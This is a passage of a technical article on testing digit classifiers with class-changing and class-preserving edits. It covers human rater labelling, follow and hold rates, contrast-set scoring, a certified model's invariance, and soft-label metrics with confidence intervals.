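A third approach uses generative models to keep the edited images realistic. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues, 2022) searches the images that such a model can produce, evaluating 5,000 per run, for the best compromises between realism, a small change and a large effect on the classifier's output. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to turn a digit of any class into any other. During training, each image is paired with a similar one from the target class, and the network learns in which direction to change the pixel values at each point between the two. The new digits keep the slant and stroke thickness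 of the old ones. This method also takes less computation than steering a diffusion model (an image generator that starts from noise and removes it gradually), because most methods that do so must run the classifier at every one of many steps. However, CounterFlow does not limit how many pixels change.

All of these methods look for a change in the classifier's prediction. Sevellec and colleagues give the standard definition, in which the counterfactual for an image x is the nearest image x′ with f(x′) = y′, where f is the classifier and y′ is the desired new label. They note that this only describes an adversarial example, so they also require x′ to be realistic for its new class, but they keep the condition that f(x′) = y′.

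That condition makes the edits useless for measuring a follow rate, the share of class-changing edits on which the model predicts the new digit. Suppose people read a new digit in each of 100 candidate edits, and the classifier follows 60 of them, for a follow rate of 60%. A method that keeps an edit only if the prediction flips would keep just those 60, and the measured follow rate would be 100%. It would also be 100% for a classifier that followed only 5 of the 100. Keeping only the edits on which the prediction stays the same gives a follow rate of zero. Edits selected this way can prove that a classifier makes a certain kind of mistake, but they can't show how often it does.

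Having human raters label the edits afterwards doesn't fix this, since raters can't recover the class-changing edits that the method discarded because the classifier ignored them. Labelling does let them remove images in which the digit never changed, such as those where the method only flipped a planted corner pixel.

Using a different classifier to choose the edits helps only somewhat, because networks trained on similar data often share weaknesses. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes how an edit that means nothing to people can fool both the classifier under study and the networks meant to check the edit. Six common quality scores miss this problem, and one competing method scored well on some of them by painting masks and textures on faces. Training a classifier on the edits and checking whether its accuracy improves does expose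 such cases, because training on meaningless patterns doesn't improve accuracy.

Counterfactual methods are still useful for deciding what to test. When Del Ser and colleagues applied theirs to a classifier that separates shoes from other footwear, the counterfactuals for a man's shoe kept its shape and changed its colour, which suggested that the classifier was very sensitive to colour. An experimenter could then vary colour and shape separately, in images chosen without using the classifier, and measure how much each affects its output.

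It may also be possible to remove the classifier from a generative method. The method of Sevellec and colleagues uses the classifier to sort the training images into classes and to supply a penalty that pushes the result towards the desired prediction. Sorting by the true labels instead and setting the penalty to zero would make the edits independent of the classifier under test, and therefore fair, though they might be less convincing.

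*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach, steering a diffusion model towards images that one classifier labels a 3 and another labels a 7. Whichever digit people see, at least one classifier is wrong, so the images help show which classifier is closer to human judgement. They can't give a fair error rate for either classifier, because the method targets disagreement between them. The most common flaw in the images is ambiguity. Wei and colleagues collected judgements from 246 people on 19,943 generated images, and in roughly a fifth of the images, the two intended digits together received less than 80% of the answers. The images also aren't edits of an original, so they have no edit size to measure.

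### Why no pixel distance can settle whether the digit changed

Human raters have to judge whether an edit changed the digit, because the edit's size doesn't determine this. The earlier example of a vertical stroke on nine pixels showed that ℓ0 size is misaligned with the oracle, since the hook, a different digit, is only 2 pixels from the original, while the shifted stroke, which is still the same digit, is 6 pixels away.

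No single limit on edit size works for both of these edits. A classifier that has to keep its prediction under every change of up to 2 pixels must get the hook wrong, but one that has to do so only for single-pixel changes may still change its prediction when the stroke is shifted. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest edit that turns x into another digit. At any x where the distance is misaligned, a classifier that resists changes larger than ε*(x) is excessively invariant, and one that resists only smaller changes can still be excessively sensitive.

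Looking for a better distance measure does not help either, since a perfectly aligned one would already solve the classification task through nearest neighbours. The proof by Tramèr and colleagues needs only ten labelled images, one of each digit. Alignment guarantees that a new 5, for example, is closer to the labelled 5 than to the other nine images.

Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if we define the distance between two images as 0 when they get the same label and 1 when they don't. But this distance only records whether the labels match and doesn't measure how large an edit is. Anyone who could build an aligned distance wouldn't need it to check edits, because they could classify the edited image directly.

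A badly misaligned distance can't determine an edited image's label, but it can still describe how much of the image the edit altered. That is all ℓ0 and ℓ∞ size need to do in a minimal-edit test.

In photographs too, a small pixel distance from the original does not guarantee that the class stays the same. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, an image in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch is the same straight-line distance from the original as one with imperceptible random noise. They also cite a case in which changing each pixel by at most 16/255, about 6% of the scale, can make a cat look like a shower curtain, while a random change of that size is meaningless. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) challenges the assumption that people's judgements of photographs withstand small pixel changes. Small changes designed using adversarially trained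 networks strongly and precisely altered the category that people saw, but those designed using ordinary networks did not. Adversarially trained networks may therefore offer a way to make class-changing edits where no donor image lines up.

### Matching edits that keep the digit

Each class-changing edit needs a class-preserving partner of the same size, made from the same original. Random noise, as in the goldfinch example, is the easiest partner to make, but it is a poor comparison for a digit. Twenty-five scattered dots don't look like part of a pen stroke, so a classifier may treat the two differently for reasons unrelated to the digit. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports a similar problem in a study that measures how adding or removing suspected shortcuts in images affects a classifier. The control edits, which were brightness changes of up to 10% and a slight blur, were too weak. The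 remedy was a placebo made with the same operation as the real edit. For digits, the partner should therefore also add or erase pieces of stroke.

The search by Tramèr and colleagues also produces material for edits that preserve the digit. In the 8-to-3 example, two of the three clusters don't change the digit. Applying only those two keeps the original, donor and operation the same, and people should still read the result as an 8. If this edit changes too few pixels, the experimenter can run the search again on training images with the *same* label, find the 8 that best lines up with the original, and copy clusters from it until the edit sizes match. A same-class donor also works for the ℓ∞ version, with the same limit. Mixing two 8s can occasionally break a loop, so these edits need inspection too.

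For edits made by hand, the comparison edit, which leaves the digit unchanged, should match both the number of pixels erased and the number added. Suppose that turning a 3 into a 5 involves erasing 9 pixels and adding 11. Thickening a stroke by 20 pixels has the same ℓ0 size but adds much more ink, so a classifier that responds to ink would react to the thickening and not to the edit that changes the digit. A better comparison edit erases 9 pixels along the outer edge of the strokes and adds 11 elsewhere along the edge, in connected runs, without closing either opening of the 3 or breaking a stroke. The changes should also be about equally strong, since fading a pixel from 1 to 0.8 and erasing it both count as one changed pixel.

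Several class-preserving partners are worth making for each class-changing edit, because a single one may happen to touch a shortcut or miss it. As with the class-changing edits, the experimenter should finish all the partners before running the classifier, because discarding those it misclassifies would raise its hold rate, the share of class-preserving edits on which it keeps its correct prediction. Human raters need to label the partners too, since an edit of matching size can still change the digit.

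## Finding out which digit the edited image shows

The digit an editor intended can't serve as the label of an edited image, because other people may not see that digit. When Tramèr and colleagues edited images by hand, with no pixel allowed to change by more than 0.3, other people read a new digit in only 26% of the edited images.

Labelling by intention can even give the worse classifier a higher score. Suppose an experimenter tries to change 100 digits, and people still see the original digit in 40 of them. A classifier that agrees with people on every image would get a follow rate of 60%. One that also switches to the intended digit in those 40 images would get 100%, although the extra switches are errors of excessive sensitivity.

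### The study with forty raters

To label their edited images, Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to classify 100 digits each. Half of each person's digits were unmodified MNIST images, and the other half were a random sample of the edited ones. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of its raters chose the same digit and that digit differed from the original label.

| Images | Share that changed label |
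|---|---|
| Unmodified digits | 0% |
| Automated edits with a small ℓ0 size | 55% |
| Automated edits, ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | 21% |
| Handmade edits, ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated edits, ℓ∞ limit 0.4 | 37% |
| Handmade edits, ℓ∞ limit 0.4 | 88% |

The handmade edits improved from 26% at the 0.3 limit to 88% at the higher one, apparently because the higher limit lets a skilled editor make the new strokes stand out enough against the old ones. The automated edits reached 21% and 37%. Since 26% is only 13 of the 50 handmade edits, chance could easily explain the difference between the two methods at 0.3, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference at the higher limit.

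The counts behind the 55% success rate for ℓ0 edits are inconsistent. Tramèr and colleagues write that, of 100 edits, 55 reached the 70% threshold for a new digit, 34 reached it for the original digit, and 18 had no consensus, which adds up to 107. In the 2019 version of the study, Jacobsen and colleagues give 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100, but their table already has a success rate of 55%. Most likely, only 48 edits reached the threshold, and 55 is the number for which the new digit received more votes than any other. Those 55 would be the 48 plus 7 of the 18 without consensus. The ℓ∞ edits at 0.3 have a similar discrepancy, since the 2019 text has 14 changed labels and the table has 21%. Recounting the human labels, which the team released, would settle the question.

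A plurality rule accepts some images that a majority rule would reject. If 33% of raters see a 3, 33% see an 8 and 34% see a 5, the plurality label is 5, even though most raters see another digit. Tramèr and colleagues used the plurality to choose which edits to test classifiers on, so their test set probably includes a few digits that people found ambiguous.

### Asking about each digit separately

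A rater who must pick one digit can't report seeing two, or none. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, allowed both by having annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. An annotator who answered "no" for all ten digits had classified the image as a non-digit, which corresponds to the oracle label ⊥.

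They chose this format over simpler ones because many people, when asked to select every answer that applies, pick the first plausible one and barely consider the rest. They also avoided asking for numerical probabilities, because people are bad at putting numbers on their own confidence. The instructions contained no examples of how to express uncertainty, since annotators might have copied them.

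To combine the answers, Pavlovic and colleagues give each "yes" a weight of 1 and each "unsure" a weight of 0.5, then scale each annotator's weights to add up to 1. The average over annotators is the image's soft label, which has a share for each digit instead of naming a single one. An alternative version also gives "unsure" a weight of 1. Here is how six people might judge a 3 that an editor tried to turn into a 5.

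| Raters | Answers | Forced choice | Contribution of each rater to the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes to 5, no to the rest | 5 | 1 for "5" |
| 2 | yes to 5, unsure about 3 | 5 | 2/3 for "5", 1/3 for "3" |
| 1 | no to every digit | 5, for lack of a better option | 1 for "not a digit" |

In the forced choice, every rater picks 5. The soft label gives 72% to "5", 17% to "not a digit" and 11% to "3". Both favour 5, but only the soft label shows that half of the raters had reservations. This is useful for small edits, which often leave traces of the old digit or produce a shape that isn't quite any digit.

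Pavlovic and colleagues had 480 annotators label about 70 images each, an average of six labels per image. An appendix lists only 160 annotators, from France, Germany and the United States, but the total of about 33,600 labels matches 480, so 160 is probably the number per country. Each annotator also saw three clear digits as attention checks, and the team excluded anyone who failed any of them.

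One set of images had 3,045 MNIST digits. The team sorted digits into easy, ambiguous and hard cases by a small network's confidence during training, then balanced the set across them, so it had far more difficult digits than a random sample. The other set had 2,484 images from Ambiguous-MNIST, a synthetic dataset in which each image is a blend of two digits made with a generative model. An existing MNIST classifier supplied the original labels for these blends.

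| | MNIST subset | Synthetic ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority agrees with the original label | 96.62% | 66.78% |
| All annotators agree | 60.37% | 19.48% |
| Result is "not a digit" | 0.62% | 1.17% |
| Average share of annotators who were unsure at least once | 14.2% | 41.8% |

A third of the synthetic labels therefore differ from what people see. Anyone who generates edited digits automatically and takes the label from the generator or a second classifier could have the same problem. The choice of labels can also change which classifier scores best. Pavlovic and colleagues trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on the synthetic labels, and it scored 87.67% on test digits with synthetic labels but 60.46% against the human majority. The same architecture trained on human soft labels scored 63.72% on the synthetic labels, 24 points lower, and 71.63% against the human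 majority, 11 points higher.

The MNIST result is harder to interpret. About 103 of the 3,045 digits did not keep their original label. Some of those labels were probably wrong, but two-thirds of the annotators were probably French or German, so unfamiliarity with American handwriting may explain some of the disagreement.

### The question changes the answer

Raters can label the same image differently depending on what they are asked to decide. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) showed this with 100 digits that LeNet misclassified after an algorithm altered some of their pixels. The researchers who made these images had found that people still read the original digit, even though some edits changed up to 14% of the pixels, or about 110.

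Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had looked at each picture and sometimes gave surprising answers. Participants then guessed the machine's answer from the nine digits other than the original. After excluding people who quit early or rushed, the study had 164 of its 200 participants left. Of these, 89% chose the machine's answer more often than chance would predict. Participants also chose it more often than chance would predict for 73% of the images.

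These percentages make the agreement sound stronger than it was. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found that participants chose the machine's digit on only 16% of images on average, compared with 11% for random guessing. A participant needed 12 matches out of 100 to count as above chance. If every participant had a 16% chance of matching the machine on each image, about 89% would reach 12, which is the share Zhou and Firestone reported.

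Even so, the experiment shows why the answer options matter. When people are simply asked which digit an image shows, they name the old one, so these edits preserve the class. If the old digit is removed from the options, every answer names a new one, and a careless experimenter could count all 100 images as class-changing. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. An oracle label should record which digit the image appears to be, so a 4 that faintly resembles a 9 should be labeled 4.

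The answer options can affect agreement with the machine more than the wording of the question. In another pair of experiments, Zhou and Firestone showed people abstract patterns with 48 possible labels. One group guessed the machine's answer, and another said what the picture was. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that both groups agreed with the machine about 10% of the time. They then kept the question the same and varied the wrong answers. When the three alternatives to the network's label were random, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of patterns. When the alternatives also shared visible features with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For example, a network had classified a pattern with a bright orange curve as a volcano, and alternatives with similar features included a lighter and a table lamp.

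Raters of an edited digit should therefore be able to choose any of the ten digits or "not a digit". If they could choose only 3 or 5, a clear majority might choose 5 even when most of them would have said 8 or "not a digit". They also shouldn't know which digit the editor wanted or see the original beside the edited image, since this would draw attention to the changed pixels.

### Errors in the original labels

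The test also needs a correct label for the image before the edit, and a few MNIST labels are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller) used an algorithm to find the 100 most suspicious labels among the 10,000 test digits. Five people looked at each of these digits alongside the given label, the algorithm's suggested label and examples of both classes, then said whether the image showed one, both or neither. A given label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five supported it.

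They confirmed 15 errors, or 0.15% of the test set. For ten, a majority preferred the algorithm's suggestion, such as a 9 where MNIST has an 8. For three, a majority saw neither digit, and the other two had no majority. The real number of errors may be higher, because nobody checked the 9,900 digits that the algorithm didn't flag.

Fifteen label errors hardly affect ordinary accuracy, but they do affect comparisons between the best classifiers. A classifier with the record accuracy of 99.91% disagrees with only nine of the official test labels, so it must agree with at least six of the fifteen that human raters rejected.

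A wrong original label can make a classifier's success look like a failure in an edit test. Suppose MNIST labels an image 8 but people read it as a 9, and an editor changes a few pixels to make it a 9. The image was already a 9, so the edit preserved the class. A classifier that predicts 9 both times is right both times, but the experimenter might discard the image because the first prediction doesn't match the official label. If 0.15% of the test labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 test digits has about a 14% chance of containing at least one bad label, and the chance is higher if the experimenter deliberately picks odd-looking digits. A simple remedy is to have raters label the originals too, mixed in with the edited images.

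Northcutt and colleagues found that label corrections were sometimes wrong even when all five reviewers supported them. This makes sense if the true label of a badly written 5 is the digit its writer intended. The correct label for an edited image, however, is the digit people read in it, so a unanimous verdict can be wrong only if a larger group of readers would have reached a different one.

### How many raters to use

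The number of raters affects how strict a 70% threshold is. With six raters, four votes are only 67%, so five must agree, which raises the threshold to 83%. Suppose 80% of all readers would see the new digit in an image. The chance that at least five of six randomly chosen raters see it is 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 + 0.8⁶, or about 66%. About a third of such images would fail, even though more than 70% of all readers would see the new digit.

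The same calculation for other groups gives the chance that an image passes the 70% rule, given the share of all readers who would see the new digit.

| Raters | Votes needed | Passes if 60% of readers see it | Passes if 80% do | Passes if 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 34% | 74% | 92% |
| 6 | 5 | 23% | 66% | 89% |
| 7 | 5 | 42% | 85% | 97% |
| 10 | 7 | 38% | 88% | 99% |
| 20 | 14 | 25% | 91% | over 99% |
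| 40 | 28 | 13% | 96% | over 99% |

Adding a seventh rater raises the pass rate of the 80% images from 66% to 85%, mostly because an image still needs only five votes to pass. But more of the 60% images also pass, which they shouldn't. Only a larger group reduces both kinds of mistake. In the 2019 study by Jacobsen and colleagues, 40 raters made about 2,000 judgements of 200 edited digits, or roughly ten per edit, so many borderline edits could have wrongly passed or failed by chance.

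Twenty raters per image seems a reasonable choice for a small test, and it isn't expensive. The annotators in the study by Pavlovic and colleagues earned about £15.65 an hour and took about 12.5 seconds per image, or roughly 5 pence per judgement. Twenty judgements for each of 200 edited digits would cost around £220, plus the recruitment platform's fees. An experimenter can save some of this by starting with a few raters and adding more where the vote is close. The experimenter has to set the rule for adding raters beforehand, because polling until an edit passes gives borderline edits several chances to pass.

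### What to do with ambiguous edits

Some edits will remain ambiguous even with many raters. If the 2019 counts are right, raters reached no consensus on 18 of the 100 ℓ0 edits. There are three ways to handle such images.

The simplest option is to drop edits with no consensus from the follow rate. This is fair to the classifiers as long as the decision depends only on the human votes, but it restricts the result to edits that people find clear, so the experimenter should report how many were dropped. The 34 edits that people still read as the original digit have a clear label and can count towards the hold rate. They should preferably be a separate group, since they contain parts of another digit and are probably harder to classify than digits with a thickened stroke.

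Another option is to keep the ambiguous edits and label each with the digit chosen most often. Suppose a classifier follows 36 of the 48 edits with a clear new digit, a follow rate of 75%. If it follows only one of the seven ambiguous edits where the new digit was chosen most often, the rate drops to 37 out of 55, or 67%. This eight-point drop comes from images where keeping the old prediction was not a clear mistake.

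The last option is to keep every edit with its soft label and compare the classifier's probabilities with the spread of human answers. This uses the most information and needs no threshold, but the share of raters choosing each digit has to be accurate. With six raters and a true share of 80%, the measured share has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 9 for twenty raters. Pavlovic and colleagues found that about six annotations per image were enough to train networks whose confidence matched human uncertainty much better; earlier work had used about 50. Training averages out the errors over thousands of images, but a test with 50 or 100 edits depends much more on each label.

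## Scoring predictions on edited images

Once raters have labelled the edited images, the experimenter can run the classifier on them and compare each prediction with the raters' label. If the edit kept the digit's defining features, the original label still applies, and any change in the prediction is an error. If the edit changed those features so that people read another digit, keeping the old prediction is an error.

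Much of the literature on pixel changes uses a different rule, which keeps the original label as long as the change to the image stays within a size limit. Using this rule, Dankworth and colleagues report that LeNet's F1 score on digits altered by up to 0.3 per pixel was 0.102 after ordinary training and 0.997 after retraining on such images. The two rules agree unless an edit turns one digit into another. They then give opposite results, because keeping the original label counts the old prediction as correct.

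### Every possible outcome

| Digit people read in the edited image | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A new digit | The new digit | Right: the model followed the edit |
| A new digit | The old digit | Wrong: excessive invariance |
| A new digit | A third digit | Wrong, but neither of the two named failures |
| The same digit as before | The same digit | Right: the model held its prediction |
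| The same digit as before | Any other digit | Wrong: excessive sensitivity |
| Not a digit | Any digit | Unscored, but counted and reported |

The third-digit row covers cases such as a 3 that people now read as a 5 and the model classifies as a 9. This error counts against the follow rate, but it is worth reporting in its own column. It isn't excessive invariance, because the model's prediction changed with the edit, or excessive sensitivity, because the digit also changed.

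*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on altered images of familiar subjects, such as a puma with five legs. The models counted correctly 17.05% of the time and gave the familiar count about 75% of the time, leaving about 8% for other wrong answers. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 percentage points and lowered the share of familiar counts by 40.58 points. About half of that drop went to other wrong answers, so anyone who tracked only familiar counts would have thought accuracy improved about twice as much as it did.

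Images that no longer show a digit are evidence about the editing method, but they can't count for or against the classifier. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compares programs that generate test images on how many valid images they produce and, separately, on how often the images keep their intended label. Two people judged each image, and the study first discarded images on which they disagreed about validity. An edit test can likewise report how many edits destroyed the digit, say 6 of 100, and score the classifier on the other 94.

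### Follow rate and hold rate

Both rates use only originals that the model labelled correctly:

- The follow rate is the share of class-changing edits of those originals on which f(x*) = O(x*).
- The hold rate is the share of class-preserving edits of those originals on which f(x*) = f(x).

Without this condition, a model could earn credit by accident. If it misclassifies a 3 as a 5 and the edit then turns the 3 into a 5, its original prediction becomes correct even though it didn't react to the edit.

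*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changed the correct count. Qwen-3B answered 138 of the unedited pictures correctly but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 cases, it repeated its original answer. Its follow rate was therefore at most 6 out of 138, or 4.3%, and at least one of the other seven answers matched neither the old count nor the new one. Rewording the question as an instruction to count the legs hardly helped, as the model still repeated its original answer in 120 of 132 cases.

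Under this condition, a weak model is scored only on the originals that are easy for it, so it could label only half of all the originals correctly and still have a high follow rate. Its accuracy on the originals should therefore be reported with the two rates. The problem is small for MNIST, where most models label about 99% of the originals correctly.

### Contrast sets and pair consistency

Two separate rates don't show whether a model gets both edits of the *same* digit right. A measure for this comes from research on text. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took examples from the test sets of ten language datasets and made small changes that usually altered the correct answer. For example, they rewrote a few phrases of a negative film review to make it positive. Researchers who knew the dataset well made the edits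 without consulting a model, typically in one to three minutes each. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

Gardner and colleagues give a model credit for a set only if it labels every member correctly, including the original, a measure they call contrast consistency. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label. If the dataset has systematic gaps, a boundary in the wrong place can still separate nearly all of the test examples. Several examples close together on both sides of the true boundary can expose the mistake, but the classifier will usually still label some of them correctly, which is why the set is scored as a whole.

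One of their tasks is to decide which part of a sentence a phrase describes. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" describes the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. A program that always chose the eating would get half of the sentences right but would never get both sentences in a pair right.

| Task | Original test set | Edited examples | Whole set right |
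|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| What does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The edited examples weren't simply harder. On film reviews, people scored 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after.

The film reviews come in pairs, an original and an edited version. The model got both right in 77.8% of pairs and only the edited one right in 84.2 − 77.8 = 6.4%. If its accuracy on these originals was also about 93.8%, it got about 6.2% of them wrong, so it got both reviews wrong in hardly any pairs. When it got exactly one right, it gave both reviews the same label, because there are only two labels and the edit changes the correct one. Nearly all of the failures were therefore failures to follow the edit, and the follow rate was about 77.8/93.8, or 83%.

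Contrast sets mostly contain edits that change the answer. In a task with two labels, a model that reversed its answer after every edit would do very well on such pairs. To catch such a model, the digit test also gives each original an edit that preserves its class. Pair consistency is the share of originals the model classifies correctly for which it also switches to the new class after the class-changing edit and keeps its original prediction after the class-preserving one. Multiplying pair consistency by the model's accuracy on the originals gives Gardner and colleagues' version, which counts the original as a member of the set.

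*Back to Square One* (2021) scores each group of similar sentences by its worst member, in part because this lowers the score a model can get by guessing. In a balanced task with two answers, guessing gets 50% of single sentences right but only 25% of pairs. Guessing evenly among ten digits gets 10% of single images right and 1% of pairs. The paper also warns that an accidental cue that works on every member of a group still gets full credit. The classifier that checks two patches for ink instead of looking for closed loops could benefit from this.

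Whole-set scores also fall as sets grow. If a model has a 90% chance of classifying each image correctly, independently of the others, it will get every image right in about 81% of pairs but only 53% of sets of six. Scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size.

All-or-nothing scoring can also hide partial ability. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) proposes a more lenient score for models that match items such as pictures and captions, giving credit when the best overall one-to-one assignment is correct. With two items and three candidates, random scores succeed with probability 1/6 under this rule and 1/9 under the all-or-nothing rule. The lenient rule suits matching because no two items share a partner. The all-or-nothing rule seems right for a digit classifier, because it labels each image without such information and users would rely on each label separately.

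### Two models with the same total

Suppose 100 original images each have one class-changing and one class-preserving edit, and models A and B label every original correctly. Model A predicts the new class for 60 of the class-changing edits and keeps its original prediction for 95 of the class-preserving ones. For model B, the counts are 85 and 70.

| Model | Follow rate | Hold rate | All 200 edits | Pair consistency |
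|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 77.5% | 55–60% |
| B | 85% | 70% | 77.5% | 55–70% |
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always changes its answer | 0–100% | 0% | 0–50% | 0% |

A and B have the same total, but A mostly fails to respond to real changes, while B mostly responds to irrelevant ones. Improving them would therefore require different remedies.

The ranges come from counting failures. Model A fails on 40 class-changing edits and 5 class-preserving ones. If the 5 come from originals whose class-changing edit it also failed, 40 pairs fail and 60 succeed. If they all come from other originals, 45 pairs fail and 55 succeed. Model B has 15 and 30 failures, so between 30 and 45 of its pairs fail and between 55 and 70 succeed. In general, with success rates F and H, pair consistency lies between F + H − 100% (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of F and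 H. B could be up to 15 points ahead of A or up to 5 points behind, and finding the actual difference requires the pair-by-pair results.

The simpler measures can reward the model that never changes its answer. It scores 100% against the original labels, which is perfect by the usual standard for resisting pixel changes. It gets 50% on all 200 edits, but that score depends on the mix of edits. With 150 class-preserving edits and 50 class-changing ones, it would score 75%, ahead of B at 73.75%, while A would rise to 86.25%. The follow and hold rates don't depend on the mix, and pair consistency is zero for a model that ignores every edit.

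### The certified model

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained digit classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under any pixel changes up to a given ℓ∞ size. One of these classifiers almost never changed its answer.

The proof replaces each pixel with a range of values and calculates how far the network's output can move. Suppose a network's score for "8" minus its score for "3" is 2a − b, where a and b are two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.5. The difference is then 0.7. If each pixel can change by up to 0.2, the smallest possible difference is 2 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1, which is positive, so no allowed change can make "3" score higher than "8". If each pixel can change by up to 0.4, the smallest possible difference is 2 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.5, and the guarantee no longer holds. Simple ranges become much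 too wide as they pass through the many layers of a real network, especially early in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined them with a tighter method of bounding the output.

A network is certified on a test digit if it scores the labelled digit above each of the other nine for every image within the edit limit. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, the best model was certified on all but 12.06% of MNIST test digits. Because certification requires the original label for every image within the limit, a certified network is guaranteed to be wrong on any of those images that people read as another digit.

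Tramèr and colleagues ran one of the released models, which had certificates for at least 87% of the test digits, on their 100 automated edits at the same limit. It matched the original labels on 96% of the edits, but it matched the human labels on only 63%. (The introduction of their paper says 60%.)

The 63% agreement is almost exactly what a model would score if it ignored every edit. Human raters saw a new digit in 37 of the 100 edited images, so a model that always repeated a correct original answer would be wrong on those 37 and right on the other 63. The agreement therefore mostly reflects how many edits failed to change the digit, rather than partial success at reading the new digits.

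The published totals also limit how many of the 37 class-changing edits the model can have followed. Following one requires predicting a label other than the original, which the model did on only 4 images, so it followed at most 4. The human-label score of 63 lowers this limit, assuming the other 63 images kept their original labels. If the model followed c edits and departed from the original label on d of the other images, it was right on c of the 37 changed images and 63 − d of the others. These add up to 63 only if c equals d. Since c + d is at most 4, the model followed at most 2 edits, about 5% of the 37. With the introduction's figure of 60%, the same calculation shows that it followed none.

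On the 50 handmade edits, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time. A model that never changed its answer would score exactly the same, because 88% of these edits changed the digit. Tramèr and colleagues call the result no better than chance, and guessing among ten digits would score 10%, but the model's behaviour on the automated edits makes it more likely that it kept its original answers. The certificates were still mathematically correct.

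### Scoring against a spread of human labels

So far every scored image has had a single correct label. Two common measures instead compare the model's ten probabilities with a soft label, and both are 0 for a perfect match.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) multiplies each human share by the logarithm of that share divided by the model's probability, then adds up the results:

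KL = Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/q(k)),

where p(k) is the human share for digit k and q(k) is the model's probability. Suppose an edit turns a 3 into something that 80% of raters read as a 5 and 20% still read as a 3.

| Model's probability for "5" | For "3" | Predicts the new digit? | Brier score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.065 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.080 | 0.09 |
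| 0.02 | 0.98 | No | 1.217 | 2.63 |

The first three models have the same follow rate. Both soft measures separate them, but they rank the overconfident model (0.98) and the hesitant one (0.60) in opposite orders. The KL divergence penalizes the overconfident model more because that model gives only 2% to an answer that a fifth of people chose.

This harshness makes the KL divergence sensitive to careless raters. If 19 of 20 raters choose 5, the last one clicks 8 by mistake, and the model gives 8 a probability of one in a million, the divergence is about 0.49. That is larger than the overconfident model's penalty on the image where raters really disagreed. The Brier score for the same mistake is about 0.005, so it seems the safer choice when each image has few raters.

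Pavlovic and colleagues use the KL divergence as their main measure and also report the Brier score. They avoid expected calibration error, a popular measure that compares a model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right, because it leaves out the probabilities of the other answers. They also report results separately for digits on which all annotators agreed and digits on which some disagreed. LeNet, trained on the original labels, matched the human majority on 93.9% of the unanimous MNIST digits and 73.9% of the disputed ones. Follow rates should be split the same way, since a low rate on disputed edits is weaker evidence of a fault.

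The classifier gives "not a digit" a probability of zero, so the KL divergence is infinite if even one rater chooses it. One solution is to leave out that answer and rescale the remaining shares. If 72% of the human label is for "5", 11% for "3" and 17% for "not a digit", the rescaled shares are 87% for "5" and 13% for "3". The experimenter should still report the 17%.

Soft scores can also detect when a model moves towards the right answer without reaching it. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* subtracts the model's score for the old answer from its score for the new one, and measures how much this margin changes between the original and the edited picture. If an edit turns a 3 into a 5, a classifier whose probability for "5" rises from 0.001 to 0.40 has responded to the edit, even if it still predicts 3.

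### How precise the rates are

With 100 edits, chance alone can move a follow rate by several points. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate p measured on n images is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the intervals did worse with fewer questions. The formula also fails completely when the measured rate is 0% or 100%. If a model follows 0 of 37 edits, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any true rate above zero.

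They recommend the Wilson interval, a corrected formula available in standard software, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely. For 0 out of 37, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 9%. For the two example models it gives:

| Model | Follow rate | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (50–69%) | 95% (89–98%) |
| B | 85% (77–91%) | 70% (60–78%) |
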